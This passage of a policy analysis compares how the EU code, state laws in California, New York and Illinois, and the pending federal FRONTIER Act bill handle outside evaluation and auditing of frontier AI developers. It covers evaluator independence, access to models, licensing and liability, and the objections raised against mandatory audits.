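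LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's introduction on 23 July and its referral to the House energy and commerce committee and the House science committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that its lead sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December as part of a larger package.

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers. On 19 November its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would keep stricter state laws. A week later, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that no new bill text had followed.

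Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry, so a majority in Congress may not be enough to enact them.

The table compares the main instruments. The last column covers the bill's licensed verifiers and leaves out its compliance audit.

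| | EU code | California and New York | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary route to complying with a binding Act | Law | Law, with audits from 2028 | Pending in the House |
| Developers covered | Signatories with the most capable models | Large developers | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
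| Outsider's task | Test the model | None required | Audit compliance with the law and the company's framework | Judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
| Independence | Evaluators must be independent and qualified | No rule | No financial interest on either side; fee may not depend on the result | Licence requires independence from the AI industry |
| Access | Adequate access, information and time | No rule | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, staff and systems |
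| Publication | Summary, where needed | The company's own framework and reports | Redacted report | Redacted report; officials can have the cuts reviewed |
| Penalty for violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, under the Act | Civil fines | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million a day |

### Testing the model or checking the policy

The European code is the only entry in this table that calls for outsiders to test the model. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers could probably test models, because they would have access to the company's systems and would propose their own benchmarks when applying for a licence. But the bill doesn't require them to, and a verifier that relied entirely on the developer's test results might still comply if the Commerce Department approved that method.

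A bill proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy programme for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would no longer choose their evaluator. Government testers would be responsible for finding what other evaluators had missed, and the department would have to hire many of those testers from a small field.

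### Voluntary commitments

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. The accord focuses on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A company could therefore drop its external auditor without breaking any law.

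Developers' own frameworks tend to let the developer decide whether to seek outside review. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises outside review "when available and feasible". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review of a risk report but does not have to. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes the forum's members as using third-party assessments "where appropriate".

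The Illinois law could make these clauses even vaguer. It fines large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a company that promises outside tests of every model takes on a legal risk that a company promising them "where appropriate" avoids. A developer that materially weakens its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days, which may discourage the most obvious changes of this kind but does not address frameworks that were weak from the start.

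The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the evaluation itself, including the evaluator's independence, access to the model and openness about the results. But evaluators make their own disclosures under the standard, and a developer that offers less than the recommended 20 business days faces no penalty.

Governments have also issued guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members include the EU, Britain, the United States and Japan. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, published in July 2026, describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI and aims for measurement methods that many countries recognise.

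Some advice from member institutes applies directly to rule-out evaluations. A French contribution on working with little time, computing power and access, summarised by the UK AI Security Institute, recommends first establishing what decision the evaluation will inform. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to say whom a test represents, such as a typical user or a skilled attacker. A model that gives little help to a typical user may still give a great deal to a specialist. The institute also wants evaluators to be as open as possible about purpose and method while withholding dangerous test questions. This guidance could make negative results easier to interpret, but it can't require a developer to give anyone access.

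### Who inspects the evaluators

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow generally accepted auditing standards, although frontier AI has few settled standards. The state does not license auditors or inspect their work. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must list everyone involved and any conflicts of interest. Only developers can be fined, so the law has no penalty for careless auditing.

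In September 2026, California passed AB 1405, a law to register AI auditors. Registration identifies auditors but does not by itself check the quality of their work. The 2025 version of another California proposal, SB 813, went further. The state would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have given developers strong reasons both to seek certification and to prefer the most lenient certifier.

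The FRONTIER Act would do the most. The Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence for misleading claims, lost independence or outdated methods. It could also do so if a model the verifier had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Officials could order further assessments to reproduce or validate earlier findings. These resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require any of them to be random. Congress's audit agency would report each year on whether the verifiers were really independent of the industry.

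The bill also gives licensed verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations might risk the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But fear of being sued helps keep financial auditors careful, and for verifiers the licensing office would have to supply nearly all of that pressure. The developer would still choose which licensed verifier to hire.

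### One evaluator under three texts

Suppose a developer pays a consulting firm a flat $5 million a year to evaluate its models. The firm also earns $50 million a year by selling the developer's products to other companies and helping those companies use them. Neither owns shares in the other. The figures are invented, but Accenture's relationship with Anthropic has the same general form.

To be qualified under the European code, an evaluator must meet requirements for expertise, information security and confidentiality, and the firm could satisfy all three. Its status would then depend on how the AI Office interprets "independent". The fee alone would probably not disqualify it, because somebody has to pay for the work. The $50 million would be much harder to defend, since the firm would lose customers by reporting that the model was dangerous. The developer would make the first judgement,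 however, and would have to explain its choice of evaluator to the office.

The flat fee is clearly lawful in Illinois, but the sales might disqualify the firm. The law bars any auditor with a "financial interest" in the developer and doesn't define the term. The firm qualifies if the term means only shares or other ownership, but not if it also includes sales that grow when the developer does well.

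The text gives some support to the broader reading. Right after the ban, the law allows a developer to pay the auditor for its services. Legislators would have had little need to add this if "financial interest" meant only ownership, though they may just have wanted to avoid doubt. The broader reading also fits the ban's purpose better, so the firm should probably fail. But a developer could reasonably argue the opposite until a court or the attorney general settled the question.

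To comply with AEF-1, the firm would have to declare both the fee and the sales as conflicts of interest. Readers could then discount its findings, though research on disclosure suggests they would do this badly. Because the standard is voluntary, it could not legally disqualify the firm.

The FRONTIER Act would probably be the strictest. An applicant for a verifier's licence would have to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry and report where its money comes from. The firm might still meet the bill's rules for compliance audits, which repeat the Illinois wording.

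### The case against mandatory evaluation

The most practical objection is that too few people can do the work. Koivula and Tlaie call the donations that support many evaluators unpredictable and insufficient. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, was less worried because he saw a growing group of small specialist firms and large accounting firms able to do the audits. He may well be right about compliance audits. An accounting firm can check whether a company followed its procedures, but it may not be able to tell whether a model's low score on a virology test reflects weak ability or weak elicitation.

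Mandatory audits could also take specialists away from better work. Suppose 40 people worldwide could assess biological risks well, and each developer's yearly audit needed four of them for three months. Auditing ten developers would take ten person-years, a quarter of the specialists' time each year. If they spent most of that time comparing documents with a checklist, they might run fewer real tests than before.

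Lawmakers have tried to give the market for auditors time to grow. Illinois moved the start of audits from 2027 to 2028. The FRONTIER Act would give very large developers at least a year to hire a verifier after the Commerce Department licensed the first one able to take on work. But that period would begin for all of them at once, even if the verifier had room for only one client.

A second worry is that audits become routine. An auditor that sees the same framework every year may learn which questions cause trouble and stop asking them, and a company may learn to produce the paperwork the auditor likes. Yearly audits are also too infrequent for AI. Anthropic released several significant models between June and September 2026. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, fathomai argues that evaluation has to keep pace with updates because a system that passed last month may behave differently today.

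An audit could do more harm by giving false assurance than by wasting effort. An Illinois auditor will report whether a developer has "substantially complied", and many readers will take a yes to mean that the models are safe. Compliance does not guarantee safety, since Boeing had followed the established process for the 737 MAX. If a clean audit led customers or officials to demand fewer capability tests, the public could be worse off than with no audit. Stating in every report that the auditor did not test the model would be an easy way to reduce this risk.

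Industry groups object to the cost, especially when rules differ between states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that replacing state AI laws with a single federal standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, and most of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers all state AI laws, so it is of very little use for estimating the cost of auditing a few large developers once a year.

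These objections are strongest against using a compliance audit in place of testing. They are weaker against the audit itself, because a compliance auditor can find some serious failures. For example, an auditor with a list of the promised safeguards and access to Anthropic's systems could have discovered the eleven-month gap in its biological-weapons filters.
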